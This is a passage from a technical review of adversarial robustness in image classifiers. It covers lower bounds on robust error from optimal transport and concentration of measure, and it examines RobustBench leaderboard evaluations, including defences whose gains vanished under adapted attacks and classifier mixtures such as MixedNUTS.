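| Earlier method with generated pictures | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| The same with squared error, weight 3 | 88.61% | 61.04% |

The change improved both accuracies in every comparison here, so some of the standard accuracy lost in robust training was avoidable. Only part of the larger network's gain came from the new loss. With squared error and a weight of 6 on the stability term of TRADES, that network averaged 86.64% standard accuracy and 60.78% under attack. Lowering the weight to 3 raised standard accuracy to 88.60% and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged.

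The remedy also leaves the usual robust error intact. For testing, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the ball, so the constant and exact definitions agree. They object to the smooth loss that replaces robust error in training. They accept that a trade-off remains in practice, and suggest that too few training examples may cause it.

### A different radius for each input

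Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, keep the demand for a constant answer but let the radius vary. They published the work more fully in 2022 as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Let $B^h(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ in which a classifier $h$ never changes its answer, and let $h^B$ be a Bayes classifier that labels places without data like the nearest data. Their adaptive robust loss is

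$$\ell^{ar}(h,x,y)=\mathbf 1\big[h(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ B^{h^B}(x)\not\subseteq B^h(x)\big]$$

Under adaptive robustness, a classifier must classify $x$ correctly and keep the same prediction at least as far from $x$ as the Bayes classifier does. The Bayes classifier always meets the second condition, so its adaptive robust error equals its standard error, and no classifier has a lower error of either kind.

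Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier, Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from the data. For each training example they find the distance to the nearest example with a different label,

$$\rho_S(x,y)=\min\{\|x_i-x\| : y_i\neq y\}$$

and require a constant answer within $c\,\rho_S$. If $c$ is at most one half, balls with different labels don't overlap. Training then uses random points from each ball as extra examples. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule still approaches perfect accuracy after this step when the labels contain no randomness, although the number of examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the dimension. Their experiments use small synthetic data sets.

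On real pictures, the estimated radius can be much too large. The smallest distance between MNIST training digits of different classes is 0.737, so with $c$ at one half, every digit gets a radius of at least 0.37. Tramèr and colleagues could already turn a fifth of digits into other digits within a radius of 0.3. Using the estimate would therefore require a classifier to give the same answer even when the true class changes, which is the mistake the estimate was meant to avoid. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 27/255, more than three times the usual budget, so the rule would make the requirement stricter for every training picture.

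Chowdhury and Urner also prove a result that limits how much blame the usual definition can bear. Let $\Phi(r)$ be the share of inputs that lie within $r$ of a point where the Bayes classifier gives a different answer. For any classifier $f$ with the best robust error at radius $r$,

$$R_{\text{std}}(f)\;\le\;R^*_{\text{std}}+\Phi(r)$$

If only 1% of inputs are that close to a border, choosing the most robust classifier costs at most one point of standard accuracy.

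They add that even when the classes are perfectly separated, a radius slightly too large can make the most robust and the most accurate classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. For example, if two equally common points at 0 and 1 have different labels, no classifier has a robust error below 50% at a radius of 0.51. A constant classifier reaches 50%, but so does a classifier with its threshold at 0.55, which labels both points correctly when nobody attacks. As in Frank's example with the rare label, accuracy is lost only if the constant classifier is chosen over the equally robust alternative.

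### Label changes at the usual image budgets

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evidence suggests that perturbations seldom change the true class. Gourdeau considers a margin between classes a reasonable assumption for CIFAR-10, though not always for MNIST, where a 3 easily becomes an 8. The reported label changes occur at larger perturbations. Suggala and colleagues cite a study of human labellers by Sharif and colleagues, which suggests that the margin condition fails on CIFAR-10 at about 25/255. They say it is unclear whether the condition holds at the usual perturbation sizes. Tramèr and colleagues say that perturbations of 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. For larger photographs, they cite a case where a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

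Standard accuracy starts to fall at budgets far below these. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, it fell by 2.6 points at 2/255, where a real change of class is hard to imagine, and by 12.6 points at 8/255. Under Chowdhury and Urner's bound, the definition alone can force a loss that large only if at least 12.6% of pictures lie within 8/255 of a border of the Bayes classifier.

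If the Bayes classifier relies on features people can't see, an invisible change to a picture might still alter which label is more probable. The experiments with relabelled pictures showed that such features carry real information about the class. But if the exact definition takes the Bayes classifier's label as the correct one, "dog" could then be the correct label for a picture that still looks like a cat. Few people who want a robust classifier would accept that, and the underlying problem would be the one Tsipras and colleagues describe.

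On MNIST, by contrast, the usual definition is clearly wrong for many digits at perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, yet robust training there lowers standard accuracy very little. The definition therefore seems most at fault on the data set with the least lost accuracy to explain.

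## The lowest robust error any classifier could reach

The explanations so far disagree about how much of a network's robust error is unavoidable given the data. For a finite set of labeled inputs, one can calculate that amount without training a classifier, by looking for inputs that an attacker can make identical.

### Pairs that no classifier can get right

If two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move either one to the point halfway between them, so no classifier can withstand attacks on both. When no input belongs to more than one such pair, each pair forces at least one separate error. The largest number of disjoint pairs, divided by the number of inputs, is therefore a lower bound on robust error. The pairs must be disjoint because one input may belong to many pairs, and an error on that input alone could account for all of them.

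Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs on a line, and ε is 0.5. Class A lies at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class B at 2.4, 5.2, 6.9 and 9. Only three pairs from different classes are within 2ε = 1 of each other: 2 and 2.4, 6 and 5.2, and 6 and 6.9. The last two pairs share the input at 6, so at most two pairs are disjoint, and no classifier can have a robust error below 2/8. The lowest possible standard error is zero, because no two inputs coincide.

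A classifier with no standard error has a robust error of at least 3/8. It answers A at 2 and B at 2.4, and since these inputs are only 0.4 apart, the attacker can replace either with the other and make the classifier wrong on both. The attacker can also cause an error on at least one of the inputs at 5.2, 6 and 6.9. Labelling everything within 0.5 of 2.4 as B, including the point at 2, protects the input at 2.4. This lowers the robust error to 2/8 but raises the standard error to 1/8.

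The classifier doesn't have to mislabel the input at 6. It can answer A in a narrow strip around 6 and B on both sides, which makes it right about 6 when nobody attacks and keeps 5.2 and 6.9 secure. Accuracy therefore conflicts with robustness only for pairs within ε of each other. A classifier that labels both inputs in such a pair correctly gets both wrong under attack, and it can secure one only by mislabeling the other. Pairs between ε and 2ε apart limit robustness but don't by themselves force a mistake on unaltered inputs. By the attack-frequency formula, the deliberate mistake at 2 is worthwhile if the attacker targets more than half of the inputs.

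With two classes, the bound from disjoint pairs is exact. By the König–Egerváry theorem in graph theory, the largest number of disjoint pairs equals the smallest number of inputs a classifier must give up to remove all conflicts. The classifier can then answer A everywhere within ε of a remaining A input and B everywhere else. No perturbation within ε can move a remaining B input into the A region, so every remaining input is secure. In the example, giving up inputs 2 and 6 is enough.

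### From pairs to optimal transport

A full distribution has infinitely many inputs, so one can't count pairs. Bhagoji and colleagues replace the count with a problem from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another as cheaply as possible. Here the piles are the distributions of the two classes. Moving material by up to 2ε is free, and moving it any further costs 1 per unit, however far it goes. Let $C$ be the lowest total cost of turning one class into the other, when each pile has a total weight of 1. Their Theorem 1 states that for two equally common classes

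$$R^*_{\text{rob}}=\tfrac12\,(1-C)$$

In the eight-point example, each class has four inputs of weight 1/4. Two of them can move at zero cost and two can't, so $C=1/2$ and the lowest robust error is 1/4, as before.

The theorem also fits Frank's first example, where labels are "positive" with probability 3/4 above zero and 1/4 below. The best robust error there at a budget of 0.2 is 40%, so the formula requires $C$ to be 20%. $C$ can't be less, because the positive inputs above 0.2 make up 60% of their class, and the only negative inputs within 0.4 of them lie above −0.2 and make up 40% of the negative class. At least 20% of the material therefore has to travel further than 0.4.

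Some classifier always attains this bound if any classifier is allowed and the set of allowed perturbations includes its boundary, as "at most ε" does. If the choice is limited to a smaller family, such as linear classifiers or networks of a certain size, the formula still gives a lower bound, but there may be no classifier in the family that attains it. The bound is therefore consistent with Nakkiran's tasks, where a perfect robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to run.

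Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof and work out two extreme cases. At ε = 0, the formula gives the standard error of the Bayes classifier. The best robust error is 50% exactly when one class's distribution can be turned into the other's without moving any probability mass further than 2ε. In that case, a constant classifier is as good as any.

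They also derive a bound from the average distance the material has to travel. If $W$ is the smallest possible average, then

$$R^*_{\text{rob}}\ge\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{W}{2\varepsilon}\Big)$$

This bound needs less information but is often too loose to use. For the eight points, the average distance is at least 3.6, so the right-hand side is negative.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends the lower bound to attackers that aren't limited by distance, such as one who erases pixels. This version counts a pair if the attacker can replace one input with the other. For an attacker with a budget ε, it counts pairs within ε instead of 2ε, so the bound is valid but lower. It gives 1/8 for the eight points, because only 2 and 2.4 qualify. Counting pairs up to 2ε apart requires a point halfway between the two inputs, which Dohmatob calls the midpoint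 property. Ordinary vectors have this property. If inputs could only be whole numbers and ε were 0.5, then 0 and 1 would be within 2ε of each other, but the attacker couldn't move either.

Dohmatob also proves that the best robust error approaches 50% as the budget grows, for any two classes whose inputs seldom lie far from their class's centre. The theorem applies only when the budget exceeds the distance between the two centres. For normally distributed classes with equal spread in every direction and an l2 attacker, Pydi and Jog show that the best robust error is already 50% when the budget is half that distance. General bounds of this kind prove that robustness must fail once the budget is large enough, but the budgets they require are far too large to be informative.

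### The best that a learner can do with a few examples

The theorem also applies when the class means must be estimated from limited data. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a learner estimates these means from $n$ examples. Given those examples, a new input comes from one of two Gaussian classes centred on the learner's best estimate and its mirror image. Bhagoji and colleagues apply the theorem to these two classes and average over all possible training sets. This gives the lowest expected robust error that any learning method can reach with $n$ examples, and it removes the logarithm separating Schmidt and colleagues' upper and lower bounds.

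The best method ignores every coordinate whose estimated mean is smaller than the budget, and reduces the other estimates by the budget before using them as weights. Schmidt and colleagues analysed simple averaging, which does neither. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates with standard deviation 5, the budget is 0.25, and the true means come from a standard normal distribution. With one training example, averaging has a robust error slightly above 50%, while the best method has a robust error of about one in seven. If the learner knew the true means, its robust error would be practically zero. In this case the shortage of examples makes some robust error unavoidable, but most of the error from simple averaging is due to the choice of method.

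### More than two classes

With three or more classes, counting disjoint pairs can underestimate the lowest possible robust error. Take three inputs from three different classes, each within 2ε of the other two. At most one of them can be secure, so the robust error is at least 2/3. But three inputs contain only one disjoint pair, so the count gives a bound of only 1/3. Dohmatob suggests treating a problem with several classes as one class against all the others. This also gives a valid lower bound, but in this example it is still 1/3.

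A classifier that answers partly at random can sometimes reach a lower robust error than any deterministic one. Suppose the three inputs form an equilateral triangle with sides of 2ε in the l2 norm. The attacker can bring any two of them to a common point, but not all three, because the centre of the triangle is about 1.15ε from each corner. If the classifier tosses a coin between the two possible labels at each meeting point, and the attacker can't predict the toss, each input has an even chance of being classified correctly under attack, so the robust error is 1/2 instead of 2/3. This doesn't help in the l-infinity norm, because any three inputs that can meet in pairs can also meet at a single point. With two classes, random answers never lower the best robust error, because the chances of error within a conflicting pair always add up to at least 1.

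*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* extends the calculation to more than two classes. This is the paper whose networks did no better than guessing at large budgets. A full calculation has to consider every group of inputs that the attacker could make identical, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of pairs.

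### Measurements on pictures

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the two-class calculation to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. From each data set, they took 2,000 training pictures from class 3 and 2,000 from class 7 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10). They computed the distance between each picture in one class and each picture in the other, marked the pairs within 2ε, and used a standard algorithm to find the largest set of these pairs in which no picture appears twice. They then trained networks adversarially on the same two-class task and attacked them with at least ten gradient steps.

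| Data | Accuracy without an attack | l2 budget beyond which training failed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 1.5 |

Even where training worked, the networks' error under attack was higher than the lowest possible value. The gap widened as the budget grew and was especially large on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack might widen it further.

The comparison uses the same pictures for the networks and the bound. A robust classifier is known to exist for these pictures, so the networks' failures on them can't be explained by a shortage of training examples, as failures on new pictures can. The gap must come from the networks or from the way they were trained.

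Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails at large budgets because much of the data then lies close to the boundary, which makes the task very hard. But for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, Pydi and Jog found that the bound was still zero at an l2 budget of 3, twice the budget at which training on cats and horses broke down. They report very similar results for other pairs of classes. So a perfectly robust classifier of these pictures existed, but training didn't find it. This is the clearest case so far of a collapse that isn't due to the data the network trained on.

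By this measure, CIFAR-10 is also the easiest of the three datasets. The attacker needs a much larger l2 budget to make its two classes indistinguishable than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, yet training on CIFAR-10 failed at the smallest budget. Photographs of a cat and a horse differ in thousands of colour values because of things unrelated to the animals, such as the background and the light. These differences make the l2 distance between the pictures large but don't help a classifier label new ones.

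For l-infinity perturbations, the bound is almost always zero. Bhagoji and colleagues found that it stayed at or near zero until the perturbation budget reached half the colour range, at which any picture can be turned uniform grey. Pydi and Jog found that it remained zero for CIFAR-10 up to 40/255, five times the usual budget. These results agree with the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured.

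### Why a sample understates the error

As with those distances, a bound of zero on a sample doesn't guarantee zero for all pictures. Let $f$ be the classifier with the best robust error on the full distribution. Its robust error varies between random samples, but on average it equals that best error. The calculation allows a different classifier for each sample, chosen using the sample's labels, and that classifier does at least as well on the sample as $f$. The calculated value is therefore, on average, no higher than the true one, and it can be too low for the same reason as a network's error on its own training pictures.

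The randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures that still passed the separation test were a sign of this flaw, which can make the calculated lowest error differ from the true one by as much as possible. If pictures have 3,072 colour values, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides each label, no classifier can get its error below 50%, even without an attacker. But two such pictures almost always differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value. In a sample of 5,000 pictures per class, the chance that any pair from different classes does not is about one in a million. The calculation would therefore almost certainly give a lowest robust error of zero for every budget up to 0.45.

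A larger sample brings the value closer to the truth, but very slowly. Dohmatob points out that the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The warning is meant for attackers estimating the best attack from samples, but it applies equally to researchers estimating the best defence. A value well above zero would be good evidence that some robust error is unavoidable on the data, whereas a value of zero is only weak evidence that none is.

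Pydi and Jog accept that the lowest possible robust error may well be above zero at large budgets. They also calculate a lower bound on robust error for pictures with random noise added, a common way of enlarging a training set. The noise turns each picture into a cloud of noisy versions, and some error is unavoidable where the clouds of two classes overlap. With the most noise they used, the lower bound for classifying cats and dogs at an l2 budget of 3 is 25%, compared with zero without noise.

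Most of this 25% comes from the noise, so it shouldn't be read as a limit for photographs. The noise's standard deviation is half the average distance between pictures of the two classes. The clouds of noise around two pictures that far apart overlap so much that a classifier mislabels 16% of the noisy pictures even without an attacker. The noise would also leave little to recognise. For example, two pictures that differ by 0.2 in every colour value are about 11 apart in the l2 norm. Half of that is 5.5, and noise with that standard deviation is several times the range of each colour value.

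### Uncertain labels

A sample also leaves out disagreement about labels. A blurry picture that could show either a cat or a dog appears in a data set once, with one label, and the calculation treats that label as certain. The calculated unavoidable error is therefore zero unless two nearly identical pictures have different labels.

The theorem allows for uncertain labels, since the distributions of the two classes may overlap. Suppose there are only two pictures, equally common and within 2ε of each other. If one is certainly a cat and the other certainly a dog, the best standard error is 0% and the best robust error is 50%. Now suppose the first is a cat 90% of the time and the second a dog 60% of the time. Calling the first "cat" and the second "dog" gives the best standard error, 25%. Calling both "cat" gives the best robust error, 35%. The uncertainty raises the best standard error by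 25 points and lowers the best robust error by 15, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 10.

Uncertainty about labels is not in itself evidence that the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness. When every label has the same chance of being flipped and the classes are otherwise well separated, the best standard and robust errors both equal that chance, and one classifier attains both. The effect depends on whether uncertain pictures lie close to pictures that people would label differently. For CIFAR-10, where standard accuracy above 99% is possible, uncertainty about labels can account for at most about one percentage point of the best standard error.

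### How far mistakes must spread

Other limits follow from the mistakes a classifier already makes. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of inputs. An attacker can cause a mistake on any input within ε of the region where it errs by moving the input into that region. If the distribution has concentration of measure, meaning here that every region containing 1% of the inputs is within ε of almost all other inputs, then no classifier with a standard error of 1% can be robust.

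Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define the concentration function as the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a region $E$ containing at least a share α of them:

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf_{E}\ \{\Pr[x\text{ is within }\varepsilon\text{ of }E]\;:\;\Pr[x\in E]\ge\alpha\}$$

A classifier with standard error $\alpha$ has robust error at least $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$. Robust error here means the exact-in-the-ball error from the previous section, which equals the usual robust error when no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

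The normal distribution is the standard example of concentration. Suppose an input has 3,072 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, and the attacker has an l2 budget. By a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the region that spreads least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, then

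$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon\big)$$

For a classifier with a standard error of 1%, this gives the following limits.

| l2 budget | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4.65 | 99% |

A typical input has a length of about 55, so a change of less than a tenth of that length is enough to make the classifier wrong on almost any input, wherever its errors lie. Several theoretical papers, beginning with a 2018 paper about data on a high-dimensional sphere, concluded from such results that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain kinds of data.

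These limits do not constrain a classifier without errors. If α is zero, the error region can be empty, in which case the attacker has nowhere to move an input and $h$ is zero at every budget. The pair-matching bound applies even to a classifier with no standard error, because it counts inputs that conflict with each other rather than inputs close to an existing mistake. In the eight-point example, a classifier can label the inputs at 2 and 2.4 correctly and still have a robust error at each. The exact definition would not count these as errors if the true label changed between the two points.

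### Estimates for photographs

Photographs aren't normally distributed, so Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated their concentration from data. They couldn't try every possible error region, so they searched only a restricted kind. For l-infinity perturbations, they grouped the pictures in the densest parts of the data into clusters, put a box around each cluster, and took everything outside the boxes as the error region. Most pictures are far from that region, so the share within reach of it should grow slowly as the allowed perturbation grows. The estimate converges to the true concentration as the number of boxes and the number of pictures grow together, if the search always finds the best boxes.

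Their results on test pictures, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

| Data | l-infinity budget | Share in the error region | Share within the budget of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% | 28.8% |

Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier with a standard error of about 6% and a robust error of about 18% at 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard error of 12.7% and an error under attack of 52.96%. For a fairer comparison, Mahloujifar and colleagues also looked for a region whose share of pictures was close to that network's standard error. They found one that contained 14.2% of test pictures, and 29.2% were either in it or within 8/255 of it, so concentration explains at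 most a little over half of the network's error under attack.

The network seemed much closer to the limit on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, its error under attack was 10.7%, compared with 8.3% for a region with a similar standard error. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as a sign that the network's robustness was near the best possible. But the search finds one region that spreads slowly, and others may spread more slowly. Finding one would lower the estimated limit and widen the gap. The gap was already wide for l2 perturbations on MNIST, where the error under attack was 20% for the best network and 2.1% for the region they found.

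*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space contains all pictures for which some weighted sum of the colour values is below a threshold. A simple formula gives the distance from a picture to a half-space, and the search needs about a tenth as many pictures to reach a stable estimate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the change raised the estimated limit that concentration places on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. An error region that starts with about 5% of the pictures therefore need not spread to more than 7%.

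An attack can add few errors when the pictures a classifier mislabels form a half-space. Suppose the average brightness of pictures is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier mislabels exactly the darkest 5%. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken a picture by only 0.03, about a fifth of the standard deviation. This brings another 2.5% of pictures into the error region, for a robust error of about 7.5%.

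Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't the main reason today's networks are vulnerable, at least on the image sets they tested. That seems right, and it removes one argument that the data force a choice between robustness and accuracy. It doesn't show that a classifier can have both, because neither search produces a classifier. Each assumes a classifier that is right about every possible picture outside a chosen region, and measures only how far that region spreads. Neither paper settles whether any network could learn to make its mistakes only in that region.

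Robust error can depend greatly on which inputs a classifier gets wrong. Suppose inputs follow the normal distribution with 3,072 coordinates, and an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.1. If a classifier misclassifies the 1% of inputs with the lowest first coordinate, its robust error is 1.3%. If it misclassifies the 1% with the lowest sum of all coordinates, the attacker can shift that sum by more than five standard deviations, and the robust error is 99.9%. Both classifiers have the same standard error, but the concentration function describes only the first, which has the lower robust error.

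Both searches also ignore labels. They count a mistake on a clear picture of a cat the same as one on a blurred picture, and they assume that every picture has one true label. Real classifiers are more likely to fail on pictures that people also find hard, and these may be close to many other pictures. Restricting the search to error regions made up of such pictures could raise the estimated lower limit on robust error but not lower it.

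## What trained classifiers achieve and what they can promise

No limit calculated so far rules out a CIFAR-10 classifier that mislabels only a few per cent of pictures, with or without an attack of up to 8/255. The best existing networks are still far from that. They mislabel about one picture in twenty without an attack and about one in four under attack.

### How the leaderboard tests a network

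Most of these figures come from RobustBench, where Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the network. They test the network with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the ones before. The first two are forms of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. One increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant, so that larger scores alone can't weaken the attack. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradients. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

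The leaderboard admits only networks on which such attacks have a fair chance of working. A network's gradients must not be zero almost everywhere, its predictions must not depend on chance, and it must not run an optimisation procedure for each prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

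The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. If anyone finds an attack that lowers accuracy further, they record the lower result in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy. A gradient-free attack that succeeds where the gradient attacks failed is a warning sign, since it suggests that the gradients are misleading.

### The best networks so far

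In April 2026, the top network in the CIFAR-10 table for perturbations of up to 8/255 came from the 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. It was trained using 300 million generated images and has a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first.

The leader has about half the standard error of Mądry and colleagues' network (6.32% against 12.86%) and less than half its boundary error (19.97% against 43.10%). Much of the older network's error of both kinds was therefore avoidable.

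The leaderboard also has an entry with a higher AutoAttack figure, 75.28%, and a standard accuracy of 93.60%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, obtained it by modifying Bartoldson's network after training. A network passes its intermediate values through simple functions called activations, and they placed a filter in front of each one. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of a channel's values over the training pictures. The filter replaces a value $a$ with

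$$a'=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The idea behind the filter is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. On another robust network, the filter with $\alpha=0.25$ raised accuracy under a gradient attack from 73.87% to 74.74% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged. With $\alpha=0.5$, it lowered both accuracies.

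The filter is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient-based attack gets no information from those values. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that attacks designed around the filter reduce robust accuracy only slightly, leaving it well above that of the original network. In the leaderboard's results, however, an attack that replaces the filter with a smooth function when computing gradients lowered robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%.

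The same happened to two other entries. MeanSparse, applied to a second network, seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%. A different defence, built on a network with 66.56% robust accuracy, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when the evaluation also included perturbations computed on the original network. In all three cases, the first evaluation overstated robust accuracy by more than the apparent gain.

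*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer result, with 95.76% standard accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, both higher than the leader's. The network is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Its developers trained it with TRADES and 50 million generated pictures. They ran the evaluation themselves, and the result isn't on the April leaderboard, so perhaps nobody has yet tried an attack adapted to this network.

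Wu and colleagues also varied the weight that TRADES gives to stability. Lowering it from 6 to 3 on a smaller transformer raised standard accuracy from 93.07% to 94.35% and accuracy under attack from 70.69% to 71.31%. Only the last step, from 3 to 2, improved one at the expense of the other, adding 0.86 points of standard accuracy and losing 0.09 under attack. The higher weights were bad settings for this network, although 5 had been best for robustness in earlier work with a different architecture.

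These results take far more computing power than most users have. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) used a single graphics card to adversarially fine-tune a transformer on CIFAR-10 after it had been trained on other photographs. It reached 85.04% standard accuracy and 43.60% under a twenty-step attack, slightly worse than the 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues.

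### Combining an accurate classifier with a robust one

Instead of training one network to do both jobs, one can combine two that each do one of them well. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities of an accurate, undefended classifier and a robust one. For each class $k$,

$$p_{\text{mix}}(k)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{acc}}(k)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(k)$$

and the combined classifier chooses the class with the highest result. The two networks need no further training.

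This method works even though an attacker can make the undefended classifier confidently wrong on almost any picture. It relies on the robust classifier's tendency to be more confident when it answers correctly, even under attack, than when it makes a mistake on an unaltered picture.

Suppose $\alpha=0.6$, and let the accurate classifier always give its chosen class a probability of 1, as Bai and colleagues do. For an unaltered picture of a dog, the robust classifier wrongly gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, while the accurate classifier answers "dog". The mixture gives "cat" $0.6\times0.5=0.30$ and "dog" $0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64$, so the accurate classifier corrects the mistake. Then suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the accurate classifier answers "dog". If the robust classifier still gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, the mixture gives them 0.54 and 0.43 and still answers "cat".

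In general, the robust classifier is certain to prevail if its favourite class leads the runner-up by more than

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which is two thirds in this example. If its lead is smaller, the accurate classifier may decide. An $\alpha$ below one half would require a lead of more than 1, which is impossible, so the undefended classifier would always decide and the mixture would have no robustness.

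The same rule sometimes certifies the mixture's answer. If the robust classifier provably keeps its answer and a sufficient lead under every allowed perturbation, the mixture keeps that answer too, however the perturbation affects the other classifier.

Bai and colleagues improve on plain averaging by exaggerating the difference in confidence. They standardise the robust classifier's scores for each picture, push low scores towards zero, and raise the results to a power. This leaves its answers practically unchanged but widens the lead of confident ones and narrows the lead of hesitant ones. The transformation has three adjustable numbers. Using the constrained approach described earlier, they choose these numbers and $\alpha$ so that as few as possible of the robust classifier's mistakes on unaltered pictures keep a sufficient lead, while a fixed share of its correct answers under attack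 do. The final search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.19% standard accuracy on the leaderboard and 69.71% robust accuracy under an attack designed for it. A single network with the robust component's architecture, also trained with 50 million generated images, has 93.25% standard accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. The mixture is about two points more accurate without an attack and about one point less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues report that mixing gained 7.86 points of standard accuracy and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy, compared with the best single robust network at the time.

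Dividing the pictures at random between the robust network and an undefended classifier would lose far more robust accuracy. If the undefended classifier were perfect on unaltered pictures and always wrong under attack, it would have to handle 29% of the pictures to gain the same two points. Robust accuracy would then fall to about 50% if the attacker knew which classifier would handle each picture. The mixture avoids most of this loss because it relies on the undefended classifier mainly where the robust one is unsure.

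The mixture can reach a pair of errors that neither component reaches alone, but no combination can pass the frontier, which by definition covers every possible classifier. If the transformer of Wu and colleagues withstands further attacks, a single network has already done better than this mixture on both kinds of error, though a mixture could also include that network.

### How much accuracy robustness costs

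The undefended network on RobustBench has a standard accuracy of 94.78%, lower than that of the mixture or the transformer. But that network is a modest one, and the best undefended classifiers of CIFAR-10 reach 99.5%, so the comparison does not show that robustness no longer reduces accuracy.

*VanillaBench*, by Niklas Bunzel, measures the cost for all 186 defended models on four of the leaderboard's lists. For each model, Bunzel subtracts the standard accuracy of an undefended one, and he repeats this with several choices of undefended model. ImageNet, the largest of the image sets, has a thousand classes of photographs, and its usual l-infinity budget is 4/255. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. (Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables, and these numbers come from the tables.)

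| Data and norm | Models | Best undefended model | Median undefended model | Matching architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, robust models lose twice as much accuracy when compared with the best undefended model as when compared with one of the same architecture. The first comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding which classifier to deploy, because choosing a robust model means giving up the best undefended one available. But it includes differences unrelated to robustness, since the best undefended models may have better designs or have trained on enormous collections of other pictures. Comparing networks of the same design is a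 better way to learn what robust training does to a network.

The matched comparison is only approximate, because Bunzel found published accuracies for the exact architecture of 90 models and used a related architecture for another 94. Leaving out the approximate matches changes the CIFAR-100 figure by 3.5 points, but it also reduces the number of models from 38 to 10, so part of the change may come from which models remain.

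Even exactly matched networks can differ in their training. Many of the defended networks were trained on millions of generated images, while the published accuracy of an undefended network usually comes from training on the original dataset. Extra images also help ordinary training, as they did in the self-training experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues. For ImageNet, Bunzel also used undefended networks trained with an older recipe, although versions trained with a better one exist. Both choices make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. They may explain why two defended models beat their matched references, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with l2 perturbations and by 0.39 points on ImageNet.

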